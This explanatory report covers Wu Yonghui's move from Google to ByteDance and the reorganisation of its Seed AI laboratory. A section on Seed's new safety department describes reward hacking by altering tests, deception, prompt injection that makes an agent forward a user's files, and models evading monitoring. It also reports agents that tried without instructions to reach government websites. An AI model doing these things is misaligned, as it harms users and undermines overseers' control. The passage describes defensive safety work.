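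Long author lists make the problem worse. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites research that found an average of about two authors per scientific paper between 1930 and 1970. It also describes "gift" authorship, in which a senior colleague is listed on a paper without having done enough work to justify it. Even without suspecting Wu of this, readers cannot tell from an author list whether a name reflects a real contribution or a courtesy.

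Formulas do not solve the problem of dividing credit among authors. *The α-Index* (2026) proposes a score based on an author's position and tests it on a medical AI paper with 93 authors. The three joint first authors each get 22.3% of the credit, while the senior author gets 0.26%, less than the 0.37% for each author in the middle. *The α-Index* acknowledges that such scoring may fail when first and senior roles overlap, as they do on Parti.

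The order of names on the Gemini paper doesn't show how much Wu contributed, because Google randomized the names within each role and declared the contributions within a role equal. The role titles help, much like the standard list of 14 roles that some journals now ask authors to choose from. But a title shows what someone was responsible for, not which decisions were theirs or whether the model would have been worse without them. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) argues for separating people who coordinate a project from those who contribute most to its content. By 2023 coordination was probably a large part of Wu's job, and little of that work is visible in a paper.

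The author lists have also grown since then. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which Google published about five months after Wu joined ByteDance, lists him with more than a thousand others. His inclusion confirms little beyond the fact that Google still credited him.

### The experience ByteDance could expect to gain

Training a model as large as Gemini causes problems that smaller projects rarely face. Google trained the largest version across several data centres, where chips failed routinely. Engineers kept spare copies of the model in memory to restart quickly, which helped raise the share of time spent on new work from 85% to 97%. They also expected a faulty chip to corrupt a calculation without warning every week or two. Wu would have seen how a laboratory plans for such failures, though *Gemini* names four other people as the infrastructure leads. Seed already had strong engineers, so Wu's judgement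 about which large models to train was probably more useful to it than his knowledge of infrastructure.

His work on single models that handled many languages, or both text and images, was more directly relevant to ByteDance's chatbot and its image and video generators.

He had also spent years on research that had to lead to a product, first for Google Translate and then for the Gemini app. Several of his former co-authors held senior posts on Gemini. Jiahui Yu helped lead its work on vision, Melvin Johnson led instruction tuning, and Orhan Firat helped lead evaluation. Wu had long worked with the kind of researchers that Seed needed to recruit and manage.

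The papers offer much less evidence about reasoning models, where Liang had admitted that ByteDance was slow. None covers training a model to reason at length, and human raters noticed no gain from reinforcement learning in GNMT.

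## How ByteDance hired Wu in 2025, and whether he returned to China

ByteDance hired Wu in the weeks after DeepSeek, a much smaller company, overtook ByteDance's chatbot in China. Press accounts soon linked the two events, and a year later the Financial Times presented his move as part of a wider return of researchers to China. The link to DeepSeek is plausible, although ByteDance would have had little time to hire him in response. It is still unclear whether Wu now lives in China.

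### How DeepSeek overtook Doubao

At the end of 2024, Doubao had more daily users than any other AI app in China. DeepSeek launched its own app on 11 January 2025 and released its reasoning model, R1, the same month. Lv (2025), in *ByteDance's Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage*, reported that the app topped Apple's free download charts in China and the United States on 27 January. The next day, 17 days after its launch, it passed Doubao in daily users. By the end of the month it had more than 20 million daily users, and only ChatGPT had more worldwide.

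The South China Morning Post also dated the overtaking to late January, using figures from the research firm QuestMobile. Its comparison of DeepSeek with ChatGPT is less sound, because it sets visits against users, and one user can make many visits. DeepSeek's website and app drew 100 million visits in a week, and the newspaper wrote that ChatGPT took two months to reach "that level of popularity", but ChatGPT's well-known two-month figure counts users.

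R1 drew so much attention because of how it reached its answers and how little it cost. A model like R1 does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so a 200-token answer that follows 5,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 26 times as much computation as the answer alone. This extra computation, which researchers call test-time compute, lets the model solve more of the hard problems in mathematics and programming without a larger network. In his December 2026 speech, printed by IT之家, Zhu said that the frontier labs had already decided in the second half of 2024 to bet on test-time compute.

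R1 performed about as well as some leading models at a much lower cost, according to Lv. This was awkward for ByteDance, which had far more money than DeepSeek and couldn't blame its own delay on a lack of resources.

At a company-wide meeting on 13 February, Liang admitted that ByteDance had been slow to follow OpenAI into long-chain reasoning and said that the problem went back years. The leading AI start-ups had begun work between 2018 and 2021, but ByteDance did not discuss models such as OpenAI's GPT until a half-yearly technical review in 2023. Liang had already made a "sense of crisis" the company's theme for 2024, so its leaders were worried well before DeepSeek released its app.

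By June 2026, Doubao was again the most widely used AI product in China, with 382 million monthly users, according to a commentary by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, *哈萨比斯“高升”，让我为字节吴永辉捏了一把汗* (2026). The quality of the models behind the app was a more lasting worry. One insider told Pandaily that ByteDance's voice model was its most successful, its video model fell short of world-class standards, and its language model was "merely average". This is one anonymous opinion, but it is consistent with what Liang told the staff.

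### Whether DeepSeek prompted the hiring

The same insider thought that ByteDance's failure to keep pace with DeepSeek was probably a key reason for recruiting Wu. 字母榜 wrote that ByteDance had lured him with a large sum after "the DeepSeek moment". Pandaily found the timing meaningful because the news came about a week after Liang's speech.

If Wu started on 17 February, as the online rumour had it, he joined 20 days after DeepSeek passed Doubao and four days after the speech. Three weeks is very little time to approach a Google vice president, agree on a post reporting to the chief executive, and have him leave the company after more than 16 years. More likely, the talks began before DeepSeek's app became popular, and Liang already knew Wu was coming when he spoke to the staff. The timing would fit better if OpenAI's reasoning model of September 2024 had prompted the hire.

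This is an inference from the dates, since no published account says when ByteDance first contacted Wu. DeepSeek may still have led ByteDance to decide faster or to offer him a bigger job. It certainly changed how people outside the company saw the appointment, which looked like a response to DeepSeek by late February but would have looked like one more expensive hire from Google in December 2024.

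### How the news came out

Rumours that Wu would lead basic research at Seed spread online on 20 February. The next day Lv confirmed the main points with a person familiar with the matter, but ByteDance had still not responded officially. On 24 February TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reported that Wu would oversee basic infrastructure and algorithm design for large models. 陳 wrote the same day that Wu's duties would also include AI for science.

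Employees who spoke to the South China Morning Post and The Information agreed that Wu reported directly to Liang. The Post's account is the best evidence because its sources could look up reporting lines in ByteDance's internal systems. The Information spoke to two other employees for *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies*, which described Wu as one of ByteDance's most significant outside hires in AI to date.

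Reporting to Liang put Wu very high in the company. Liang's other direct reports included all of ByteDance's top executives and Shou Zi Chew, the chief executive of TikTok. The Information's March 2025 chart of ByteDance's management covered more than 70 executives, only 12 of whom reported to Liang.

### How Wu and Zhu divided Seed

Accounts of what happened to Zhu conflicted from the start. Pandaily, citing insiders quoted by a Chinese outlet, reported that Wu would replace him as head of both Seed and its language-model team. ByteDance told reporters that the two men would divide basic research and applications between them. TechNode still described Seed as "led by Zhu Wenjia".

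The company's description of Wu's job as "basic research" was formally correct but understated his role. Several team leaders who had reported to Zhu began reporting to Wu, and the South China Morning Post named two of them: Li Hang, head of research and director of the AI Lab, and Xiang Liang, who ran applied machine learning and had led the development of the Doubao language model. Doubao was the company's main commercial model, so ByteDance would have had little reason to put Xiang under Wu if Wu's job had been limited to long-term research.

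Huang Wenhao also began reporting to Wu, which gave Wu a say in how Seed evaluated its models as well as how it built them. Huang had co-founded the start-up 01.AI, where he led the training of Yi-34B, a model that once topped a public ranking of open models. He joined ByteDance in August 2024 and at first planned and managed technical projects. After Wu arrived, he mainly evaluated models and also helped with recruitment and planning future research, according to 凤凰网科技, which reported in November 2026 that he had left.

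Zhu's Application Team worked inside Seed, preparing models for products, while Flow, a separate unit, builds the Doubao app. In August 2026, Seed renamed the team the post-training department for conversation, according to Webull, a share-trading platform that also carries company news. So in 2025 Wu and Zhu split the work of making a single model. Wu had most of the work that produced its underlying ability, and Zhu had much of the work that fitted it to Doubao's users.

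Such a division is hard to maintain because the two halves depend on each other. If a chatbot reasons badly, the fault may lie in the base model or in the later training, and under this arrangement only Liang had authority over both. Still, 字母榜 reported that at a March 2025 meeting of all Seed staff, the two men jointly made Liang's goal of pursuing the limits of intelligence the department's first aim.

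The arrangement ended when Zhu began reporting to Wu. 字母榜 dates this to the middle of 2025, while 雷峰网 gives October. October is the better date because 雷峰网 names the month and covers the management of Seed in more detail, while 字母榜's commentary makes at least one mistake about Wu's career, saying he spent all 17 years at DeepMind. Neither outlet cites a company announcement. If the change came in October, Wu and Zhu had shared the leadership of Seed for about eight months.

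Pandaily's insiders were therefore early. Wu did not replace Zhu in February 2025, but by the end of the year he was the undisputed head of Seed, and Zhu stayed on under him. ByteDance may have planned this from the beginning and given Wu time to learn the department, or it may have tried two leaders and found that this worked badly. The published accounts fit either explanation.

### Testing the Financial Times account

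In April 2026, the Financial Times said that Wu had given up a senior role and returned to China, and that he was leading ByteDance's work on its next generation of large language models. It placed the move within the past year.

Wu's seniority at Google is well established. He was a Google Fellow, and the only higher technical rank was Senior Fellow, which according to 陳 just two people held in February 2025, Jeffrey Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat. He gave up that role for one with much more authority. He had not been one of Gemini's two overall technical leads, but at ByteDance he reported to the chief executive from his first day and within a year ran the entire laboratory.

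The description of him as leader of the language-model effort was also correct when the newspaper printed it. It would have been disputable in the spring of 2025, when Zhu ran a large part of the work and reported separately to Liang, but by April 2026 Zhu had been under Wu for about six months. Later reports also support the description. Webull reported that the heads of the four departments Seed created in August all answered to Wu, and according to 經濟通 so did the head of the safety department formed in October. In June 2026 Tech Buzz China still listed Wu as head of foundational research, the title he was given on arrival, which by then understated his position.

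Wu was also responsible for video, robotics and other research, which the newspaper's description left out. He does not have final authority over any of this work. Zhang controls ByteDance through his super-voting shares, as The Information noted on its chart, although he has no executive title or board seat.

ByteDance confirmed Wu's role in February 2025, about 14 months before the article and so about two months outside the twelve-month period the article gives for his move. The error hardly matters for judging his career, but it matters more if the newspaper's total of relocations covers the same twelve months, because its leading example would then fall outside that period.

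### Where Wu works

Most readers would take "returned" to mean that Wu moved to China, and the evidence for that is poor. He did return in a looser sense, since he took his first degree in Nanjing, built his career in the United States, and now works for a Chinese company.

Tech Buzz China's profile labels Wu a "Returnee" but gives his location as San Jose, California. The page is also tagged "Needs research", so its compilers evidently considered it unfinished. LabIndex, another online directory, also lists him in San Jose. Both put Seed's staff at about 1,500, so one may have drawn on the other, or both on the same source, which makes their agreement about his location weaker evidence.

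The two directories that place Wu in San Jose may be out of date. The city is a short drive from Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters and where Wu's 2010 paper listed his address, so the directories could have taken his location from an old professional profile. However, the location is specific, and both directories list it alongside his ByteDance post.

Another account places him in Beijing, where ByteDance is based. That would be a natural location for the head of a department whose chief executive and largest product are Chinese, but this is an inference from what is likely. 字母榜 reported that the staff of ByteDance's three main AI units, which cover products, models and infrastructure, are spread across Beijing, Singapore and the United States. Wu could run Seed from any of these places, or divide his time between them.

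In February 2025, Lv, TechNode, Pandaily and the South China Morning Post described Wu's new employer, duties and superior, but none of them mentioned a move to another country. Later writers may have assumed one, since it is easy to write that someone born or educated in China "returned" there when they joined a Chinese company.

The public record doesn't establish whether Wu returned to China. The San Jose entries are the most specific evidence available, but they are too weak to overturn the report in the Financial Times, which may have had its own sources. A statement from Wu or ByteDance, or a recent document giving his place of work, would settle the question.

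Where Wu lives makes little difference to ByteDance, which has his judgement and experience either way. It matters more for counting the researchers the United States has lost. If he lives in San Jose, he could join another American laboratory without moving, and ByteDance's hiring of him is an example of a Chinese company competing for talent inside the United States. If he lives in Beijing, he is one of the people the Financial Times was describing.

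### How common such moves are

The Financial Times's figure of more than 30 relocations came from three headhunters. Headhunters are well placed to notice senior moves, including some that no public source would record. But they miss people whom companies recruit directly, and two headhunters may count the same person. They also profit when employers believe the market is busy. Above all, the figure doesn't include the size of the group these people left, and 30 departures would be a serious loss from a group of 300 but a minor one from 10,000.

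A study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, tracked a defined group of researchers, so the share who left the United States can be calculated. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) began with a sample of 675 researchers whose papers had been accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. They used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. By that measure, exactly 100 people in the sample were of Chinese origin and worked at American institutions in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang then checked where those 100 worked in 2025.

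| Where they worked in 2025 | Researchers |
|---|---|
| American institutions | 87 |
| Chinese companies or universities | 10 |
| Institutions in other countries | 3 |

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Historically, about 90% of the Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates have stayed long term, so the result suggests that political tension since 2019 had not driven this group out.

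With a sample of only 100, the true share who went to Chinese institutions could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, assuming the sample was drawn at random from a much larger population. Even at 18%, a large majority would be in the United States.

The two sets of numbers are compatible. Ten departures from 100 people over six years is about 1.7 a year, and at that rate a pool of 1,800 researchers would lose 30 a year. Nobody has established how large a pool the headhunters' 30 came from, or whether the headhunters used the same standard of seniority as the conference sample, so their figure alone cannot show that departures have sped up.

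The Carnegie figures cannot rule it out either. Sheehan and Zhuang followed a group fixed in 2019, which leaves out everyone who arrived or became prominent afterwards, as well as company engineers who rarely publish. An average over six years would also hide a sharp rise in the last few months, and the Financial Times article appeared four months after the study.

Wu could have been in the sample, because he co-wrote GPipe, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang sorted people by the institution they worked for, so he would presumably have counted among those who went to China even if he had never left California. They discuss only one of the ten by name, Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

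Yang's case also shows why a low count of returnees can mislead. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the few who went back tended to be influential. Two of the ten founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at some of China's top universities. Wu's appointment is important because one person who starts or runs a laboratory can matter more than dozens who join one.

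The larger change may be among researchers who never leave China. Chinese institutions employed 11% of the leading researchers sampled from the 2019 conference and 28% of those sampled from the 2022 one, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Researchers of Chinese origin rose from 29% of the authors to nearly half. The later survey reported that more researchers were staying in China for graduate study and work, but did not publish their share. If that continues, ByteDance will be able to hire more of the people it needs in China, and fewer of its senior researchers will have worked abroad first, as Wu did.

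Some people who move from American companies to Chinese ones later leave. Qiao Siyuan, who had worked at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance at about the same time as Wu. By November 2025 he had left for Meta, according to GMT8 Press' *ByteDance Seed's core member of the language model team, Qiao Siyuan* (2025). Jiang Lu, who had worked on video generation at Google, joined ByteDance in 2024 and went to Apple the following year. Neither man stayed long, which a count of arrivals would not show.

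## How Seed was reorganised under Wu

ByteDance had started to change how it did AI research before Wu arrived. It announced Seed Edge, its long-term research programme, about a month before his appointment, and had been moving research teams into Seed since 2023. Wu's own changes mostly brought together people who had been doing the same kind of work in different teams.

### Seed Edge, which Wu inherited

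Rumours spread in the second half of 2024 that ByteDance would open a separate institute for research on large models. The company replied that it planned to strengthen such research but had not decided on an independent institution, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Seed Edge, Doubling Down on AGI Research*. It launched Seed Edge inside Seed on 23 January 2025. TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seed Edge for AI innovation aiming for AGI* (2025) contrasted the programme with ByteDance's earlier habit of developing models quickly and with fewer resources. 字母榜 says Wu and Zhu launched it around a staff meeting in March 2025, but Seed had announced it two months earlier.

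That announcement, ByteDance Seed's *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (2025), sets out five research directions. One is reasoning, which Seed's researchers thought was still at an early stage even after OpenAI's first reasoning model. They wanted to give reinforcement learning as much computing power as pre-training, alternate between the two, and find ways of using extra computation per answer that would work across many kinds of problem.

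Another direction was perception. Seed wanted models to use the same internal representation for understanding images and sound as for generating them. It also wanted them to learn from raw recordings of the world, so that their knowledge wouldn't be limited to what people have written down.

The third direction is designing models and hardware together. Transformers are efficient largely because their calculations suit GPUs, so a different chip might favour a different type of network. Seed proposed designing models around the next generation of chips, for training and everyday use.

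The search for new ways of learning is the most radical of the five. Seed's researchers hoped to improve on next-token prediction, large-scale pre-training followed by alignment, and back-propagation, the backward pass used to adjust a model's parameters. Today's large language models depend on all three, so a replacement for any of them would be a major discovery, and most attempts will probably fail.

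The last direction, which Seed called the next scaling direction, was to find something besides pre-training and test-time compute to scale up to make models more capable.

The list had changed by November 2026, when ByteDance Seed's *Seed Edge* page named four areas: reasoning, perception, model design and agents. New ways of learning and the next scaling direction no longer had their own headings, although the reasoning area now included models that keep learning while in use. The page presents two results. One is a looped language model, which reuses the same layers several times to do more computation without adding parameters. The other is EdgeBench, a test of how agents learn from the environment they work in. Agents were a commercial priority for ByteDance by then, so the programme may have moved closer to the company's products, though agents also raise many basic research questions.

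Staff elsewhere in ByteDance work to OKRs ("objectives and key results", targets for a fixed period) and are reviewed every six months. In March 2025 ByteDance Seed promised members of Seed Edge a longer review cycle. The later page rules out both OKRs and half-yearly reviews, so that managers judge people on the long-term impact of their work. Seed has not published the length of the cycle or named the reviewers.

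The programme also allocates its own computing power, project by project, which may matter as much as the reviews. Otherwise, a researcher with a five-year question would have to borrow chips from a team with a release deadline, and usually wouldn't get them.

字母榜 saw a weakness in the arrangement. ByteDance could remove the targets from Seed Edge but not from the rest of Seed, because Doubao and Volcano Engine's customers need new models on a schedule. Most of the department, the part Wu had to reorganise, therefore still worked to quarterly targets and benchmark rankings.

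### The end of the AI Lab

ByteDance created Seed in February 2023 with staff from its search, applied machine learning and AI Lab teams. The AI Lab's language group joined Seed later that year, and the team behind the video generator PixelDance followed in 2024. In April 2025, two months after Wu arrived, Seed absorbed the rest of the AI Lab.

Wu led the department that gained from the merger, but he was finishing a process that ByteDance had begun two years earlier. Li Hang, the lab's director, already reported to him. The merger left ByteDance with one main AI research organisation instead of two with overlapping subjects. It also broadened Seed, whose work on world models and AI for science came from the old lab, according to Zhang Chi, a former Seed researcher.

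### Shared data and code, and one head for multimodal work

Wu's first reported project of his own was to learn what everyone at Seed was working on. He held intensive talks with hundreds of core researchers, then reorganised the research directions and unified Seed's data and code, according to Hua Hua's 2026 column for 钛媒体, *Zhang Yiming, faithful, expressive, and elegant*. The column relies on unnamed public reports, and ByteDance hasn't described the talks, so the number of interviews is only a rough guide.

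When teams keep separate data and code, the company may pay twice to clean the same web pages. If one team then gets a better result, nobody can tell whether it came from the team's idea, its data or its code. Unifying data and code lets a researcher change one thing and measure the effect. It also lets the speech team use a method that worked for text without rebuilding it.

Zhang, a former Google intern, considered Google's internal tools far better than ByteDance's. Wu knew those tools, and it's plausible that he was trying to bring some of their strengths to Seed, though no published account gives this as his motive.

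In July 2025 Zhou Chang, who had come from Alibaba, took charge of multimodal interaction and world models, reporting directly to Wu. The Information noted that world models could be used in video games and to train the software of robots and self-driving cars. Generating a convincing video of a falling cup and predicting where the cup will land require much of the same knowledge. Having one person run both kinds of work made it easier to share methods and settle disputes over chips, such as the one later that year over the size of the video model.

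The arrangement depended heavily on Zhou and did not last. By November 2026 he had left to start his own company, 凤凰网科技 reported.

### A researcher's year inside Seed

Zhang joined Seed around the same time as Wu and left after a year to become an assistant professor at Peking University. He described the job in April 2026 on Into Asia's podcast *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*.

Zhang belonged to a mathematics team that trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The team's goal was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Zhang thought the company wanted the medal mainly for publicity. The team's system reached silver-medal standard in the summer of 2025, and the team then became responsible for how well Seed's main models did at mathematics. Much of that work was cleaning data for existing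 training methods. Zhang found it dull and felt he was wasting his time.

His hours were nominally long but fairly relaxed. People arrived between 10:30 and 11:00 a.m. and left between 9:00 and 9:30 p.m. Nobody scheduled meetings between noon and 2:00 p.m., when many staff slept, and dinner took an hour or more, which left seven or eight hours of work. The team had one regular meeting a week.

The pressure came from benchmarks, because each team leader was responsible for the scores on particular tests, and a researcher whose model fell too far behind could get a worse evaluation. Zhang called the result "benchmaxxing", meaning that teams worked to raise scores that did not carry over to real use. He thought the strain was greater in the pre-training and post-training teams, which had to fix faults in models the public was using.

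Those teams also got the fastest chips. Zhang's team used the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. He repeated a rumour that Google could take a model through pre-training and post-training in three months, while ByteDance needed about six. If so, Google could learn from about twice as many attempts each year. Zhang blamed a shortage of chips and weaker data and software. Wu could improve the data and software by reorganising Seed, but not the supply of chips.

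Zhang is one person from a small team, and since he left because he preferred research, he may remember the routine work as duller than it was. Still, his account fits 字母榜's criticism. A team that started with a research goal was helping to deliver products within months. Seed Edge was supposed to protect its own members from this kind of shift.

### Recruits, departures and the size of Seed

Wu's arrival may have helped Seed attract Qiao Siyuan from Google, but Qiao stayed less than a year. He finished a doctorate at Johns Hopkins University in 2021, followed Wu from Google in early 2025 and became a core member of the language-model team, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance’s Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). By November he had gone to Meta. Whether Wu recruited him personally isn't known.

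Qiao was one of seven core researchers who left Seed in 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *ByteSeed has seen another core member leave* (2025). Another was Tian Zhi, a mentor in the Top Seed programme for new doctoral graduates. 聯合新聞網 reported that Kong Tao, the head of the robotics team, left that June.

By a broader count in the spring of 2026, nearly 70 technical staff had left over the previous year. About 30 of them went to Tencent, where they worked on computing infrastructure and data, according to 經濟通. 字母榜 reported in August that rivals had hired away an entire data-processing team. Such losses would have hurt Wu's plans in particular, because shared data and code need people to maintain them.

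ByteDance also kept hiring. In February 2026 it was advertising nearly 100 Seed jobs in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance hiring for AI team in US*. In April it recruited Guo Daya, a leading researcher at DeepSeek, to work on agents.

How serious 70 departures are depends on the size of the department, and the estimates vary widely:

| Date | Estimated staff | Source |
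|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 200, apparently in mainland China only | 聯合新聞網 |
| February 2025 | More than 1,000 | Hua Hua |
| June 2025 | Perhaps more than 300 regular employees, apparently in mainland China only | 聯合新聞網 |
| June 2026 | About 1,500 | Tech Buzz China |
| August 2026 | About 2,000 | 字母榜 |
| December 2026 | About 1,000 | 雷峰网 |

The figures of 200 and 300 are almost certainly too low for the whole department. 字母榜 counted 967 people credited on Seed's papers, and although that total may include interns, outside partners and people who have left, it would be hard to reach with 300 employees. The other estimates may differ because some include interns or data workers and others don't, so they can't be used to tell whether Seed grew or shrank under Wu. For 2026, the evidence supports only a range of 1,000 to 2,000 staff, which means the 70 departures were between 3.5% and 7%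 of the total. The loss was modest overall but larger for the infrastructure and data teams.

In May 2026 ByteDance offered Seed's staff the right to buy "Doubao shares" at $13 each, 經濟通 reported, citing the Financial Times. These were the company's first shares tied to a single business unit. They let researchers profit if Seed grows, whatever happens to ByteDance's other businesses, which gives them a reason to refuse a rival's offer.

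### The departments of August 2026

The largest reorganisation came in August 2026, when Seed set up four departments within its foundation-model team. Three were new, and the fourth was Zhu's Application Team, renamed.

The first, Pretrain Data, merged the groups that had been preparing training data separately for text, programming, vision and speech, according to Webull. Seed was planning a much larger model and an "omni" model, a single network that handles all of these types of data. With a fixed amount of computing power, every hour of training video takes the place of some text or code. Four separate teams would each have a reason to ask for more of their own material, and none would be responsible for the mixture. A single department can choose the mixture and ensure that the sound, pictures and captions of one video go into training together.

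Horizon RL did the same for reinforcement learning, bringing together groups from post-training, reasoning and visual understanding. Its job is to raise the limit of what the models can do, whatever product they are used in. Before the department existed, ByteDance Seed had used the name Horizon for research on how far long reasoning could go, with the aim of solving problems that people can't yet solve.

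Until these two mergers, several teams worked on the same problem and competed for the same chips. Two teams may try different methods, so if one fails the company still has the other. But the company has to pay for both, which becomes harder to justify as training runs get more expensive, and the losing team has little reason to share what it learned. The drawback of the new arrangement is that a bad decision by the head of pre-training data now affects every model Seed makes.

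Seed split the work of adapting models to products between two groups. Product Posttrain-Chat, under Zhu, prepares models for conversation with consumers. Product Posttrain-Work, under Qin Yujia, prepares agents for office tasks and business customers. Qin joined ByteDance in 2024 and had worked on agents that operate a computer, according to ByteDance Seed's *Top Seed Talent Program* page.

The two jobs need different training. A user can judge a chatbot's answer within seconds, and often wants it short and friendly. An agent that prepares a company's accounts may take a hundred steps, and an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Training a model to give answers users like won't necessarily teach it to check its work.

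The Work department also gave work on agents a permanent place in Seed, which it seems to have lacked. Hua Hua repeated a LatePost report that each time Seed trained a programming model in 2025, managers said it would be the last. But the departments' responsibilities overlap, because Qin's department also supplies the models that carry out tasks in Doubao and its overseas version, Dola. TechNode described the whole reorganisation similarly.

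All four heads report to Wu, but he still doesn't control all the data. In the same month ByteDance created a separate AI data and safety department at the same level as Seed. Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive, runs it, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Her department finds, generates, cleans and grades data for the foundation models. Seed's Pretrain Data department will have to agree with it on what good data is, and the two could easily duplicate work again.

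### The Alignment and Preparedness department

On 13 October 2026, the Chinese news site The Paper reported that Seed had emailed its staff about a new department, Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Preparedness means getting ready for dangers that more capable models may bring. Yan Lin runs the department and reports to Wu. The Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team moved into it, according to The Paper's report as carried by DoNews.

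Large-model teams in China had mostly left this work to company-wide compliance departments. The Paper described Seed as the first leading Chinese laboratory to give it its own department. Seed had already named a separate head for AI safety in the August reorganisation, and the Responsible AI team existed before then. That team's research went beyond safety. One paper on Seed's *Responsible AI* page presents an agent with long-term memory, which is mainly an advance in capability.

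The new department's main tasks are writing specifications of how models should behave, testing whether the models are safe, training them to follow the specifications, building protective systems around them and monitoring them for risks. It focuses especially on agents and on the dangers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

According to a ByteDance job advertisement, researchers will use reinforcement learning to teach agents to check that they have permission, recognise risks and stop when they should. They will also try to reduce deception and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by altering a test so that faulty code passes. They are also expected to make safe behaviour carry over to new tasks and survive later training. This is difficult at Seed because the Work and Chat departments both adjust models for their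 own products, which could weaken the safe behaviour taught by Yan's staff.

Other researchers will work with outside specialists to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. They will also build programs that attack Seed's models automatically. One such attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent is likely to read. If the agent can send email, a hidden instruction could make it forward a user's files. The team will also monitor models' actions, written reasoning and internal states, and measure how easily a model could evade this monitoring.

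ByteDance had several reasons to act when it did. Seed's newer models can use files and software on a person's behalf, so their errors can do more harm than a wrong answer in a chat. On 30 September OpenAI had disclosed that it was notifying more than 100 organisations about its agents' unexpected behaviour, and on 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried, without instructions, to reach American government websites, IT之家 reported. In May, Chinese regulators had issued guidelines requiring agents to stay within their permissions and leave the final decision to users. Seed also had a commercial motive, because its staff believed that safety determines whether customers can use models on a large scale.

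Seed opened the department with a worldwide search for ten researchers, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Ten is the initial number, and the posts are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. The advertised base salary is $254,400 to $588,000 a year. Ten people would be at most 1% of Seed, but the department also includes transferred staff, whose number ByteDance has not published.

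It has promised the team "substantial compute resources", again without giving a figure. Reinforcement learning on long tasks uses so much computing power that even ten excellent researchers would achieve little with few chips. The team will compete for chips with departments that have models to release.

Because Yan works under Wu, he can take a problem straight to the person who runs every stage of training. But the arrangement could also hurt, because Wu has to make Seed's models more capable quickly. In January 2026 Liang told staff that the models must rank among the industry's leaders that year. If Yan's team finds a serious fault a week before a release, Wu will have to weigh the risk against a delay he will have to answer for.

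In the job advertisement, ByteDance says only that the team's evidence will "guide" decisions about development and deployment. In an analysis for the financial site 华尔街见闻, 郑嘉意 (2026) noted that ByteDance had not disclosed whether the department takes part in release reviews, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. It is also unclear how its work fits with that of other teams, since ByteDance has advertised for a data team that also evaluates and attacks Seed's models. Having two teams test the models might catch more faults, or each team might skip checks it assumes the other has done.

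To show that the department has real influence, Seed could state publicly, before testing a model, which results would make it add safeguards or hold the model back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly ties stronger protections to set levels of capability. Seed could also let outside testers examine models before release and publish what they find, including the failures. More hiring or more published research would be weaker evidence, because a company can fund good safety research and still ignore it when a release is due. The strongest evidence would be a model that Seed released late, or without some ability, because of what Yan's staff had found.

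## Seed's language models since 2025 and how they score

Seed released five main language models or model families between April 2025 and June 2026. The first came out less than two months after Wu joined, so it mostly reflects other people's decisions. Seed2.0, released in February 2026, is the best test of his leadership, because he had been at ByteDance for a year by then and Seed published detailed scores for it.

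### The 2025 models

Seed's first major language model after Wu's arrival was Seed-Thinking-v1.5, which it published on 10 April 2025. It is a reasoning model, the kind Liang had admitted ByteDance was slow to build. Seed trained it with reinforcement learning. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion parameters, of which it uses 20 billion for each token. It scored 86.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, and 77.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. ByteDance reported that the model beat DeepSeek's R1 by 8% in win rate on tasks that need little reasoning.

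Wu deserves little credit for this model. If he started on 17 February, as rumoured, he had been at ByteDance for 52 days. Work on the model probably began in 2024, since Zhang Chi had heard that ByteDance took about six months to train one.

Some of Seed's most influential technical work also predates Wu. In his December 2026 speech, Zhu dated two examples, VeRL and Hyper-Connections, to 2024. VeRL is software that uses chips more efficiently during reinforcement learning and is now one of the main open tools for it. Hyper-Connections changes the residual connections that Wu's team had used in GNMT by splitting their single stream of information into several parallel ones, so more can pass from layer to layer. Zhu said this made mixture-of-experts models converge 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek later developed the idea further and used it in its V4 model.

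The open Seed-OSS models, released in August 2025, let users set a "thinking budget" that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. They could also take in up to 512,000 tokens at once, according to NVIDIA's *bytedance / seed-oss-36b-instruct*. Zhu later disclosed that Seed had pre-trained them on Chinese chips. That experience may be more valuable to ByteDance than the models' scores, because the company has limited access to Nvidia's best products.

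With Seed1.8, released in December 2025, Seed moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) describes a single model that searches the web, writes and runs code, and operates programs by looking at the screen, using the result of each action to choose the next. Users can choose among four levels of reasoning. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Seed1.8's score rose from 45.0 at low effort to 55.0 at medium, in fewer than 50 steps. With 150 steps it reached 67.6, compared with 54.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

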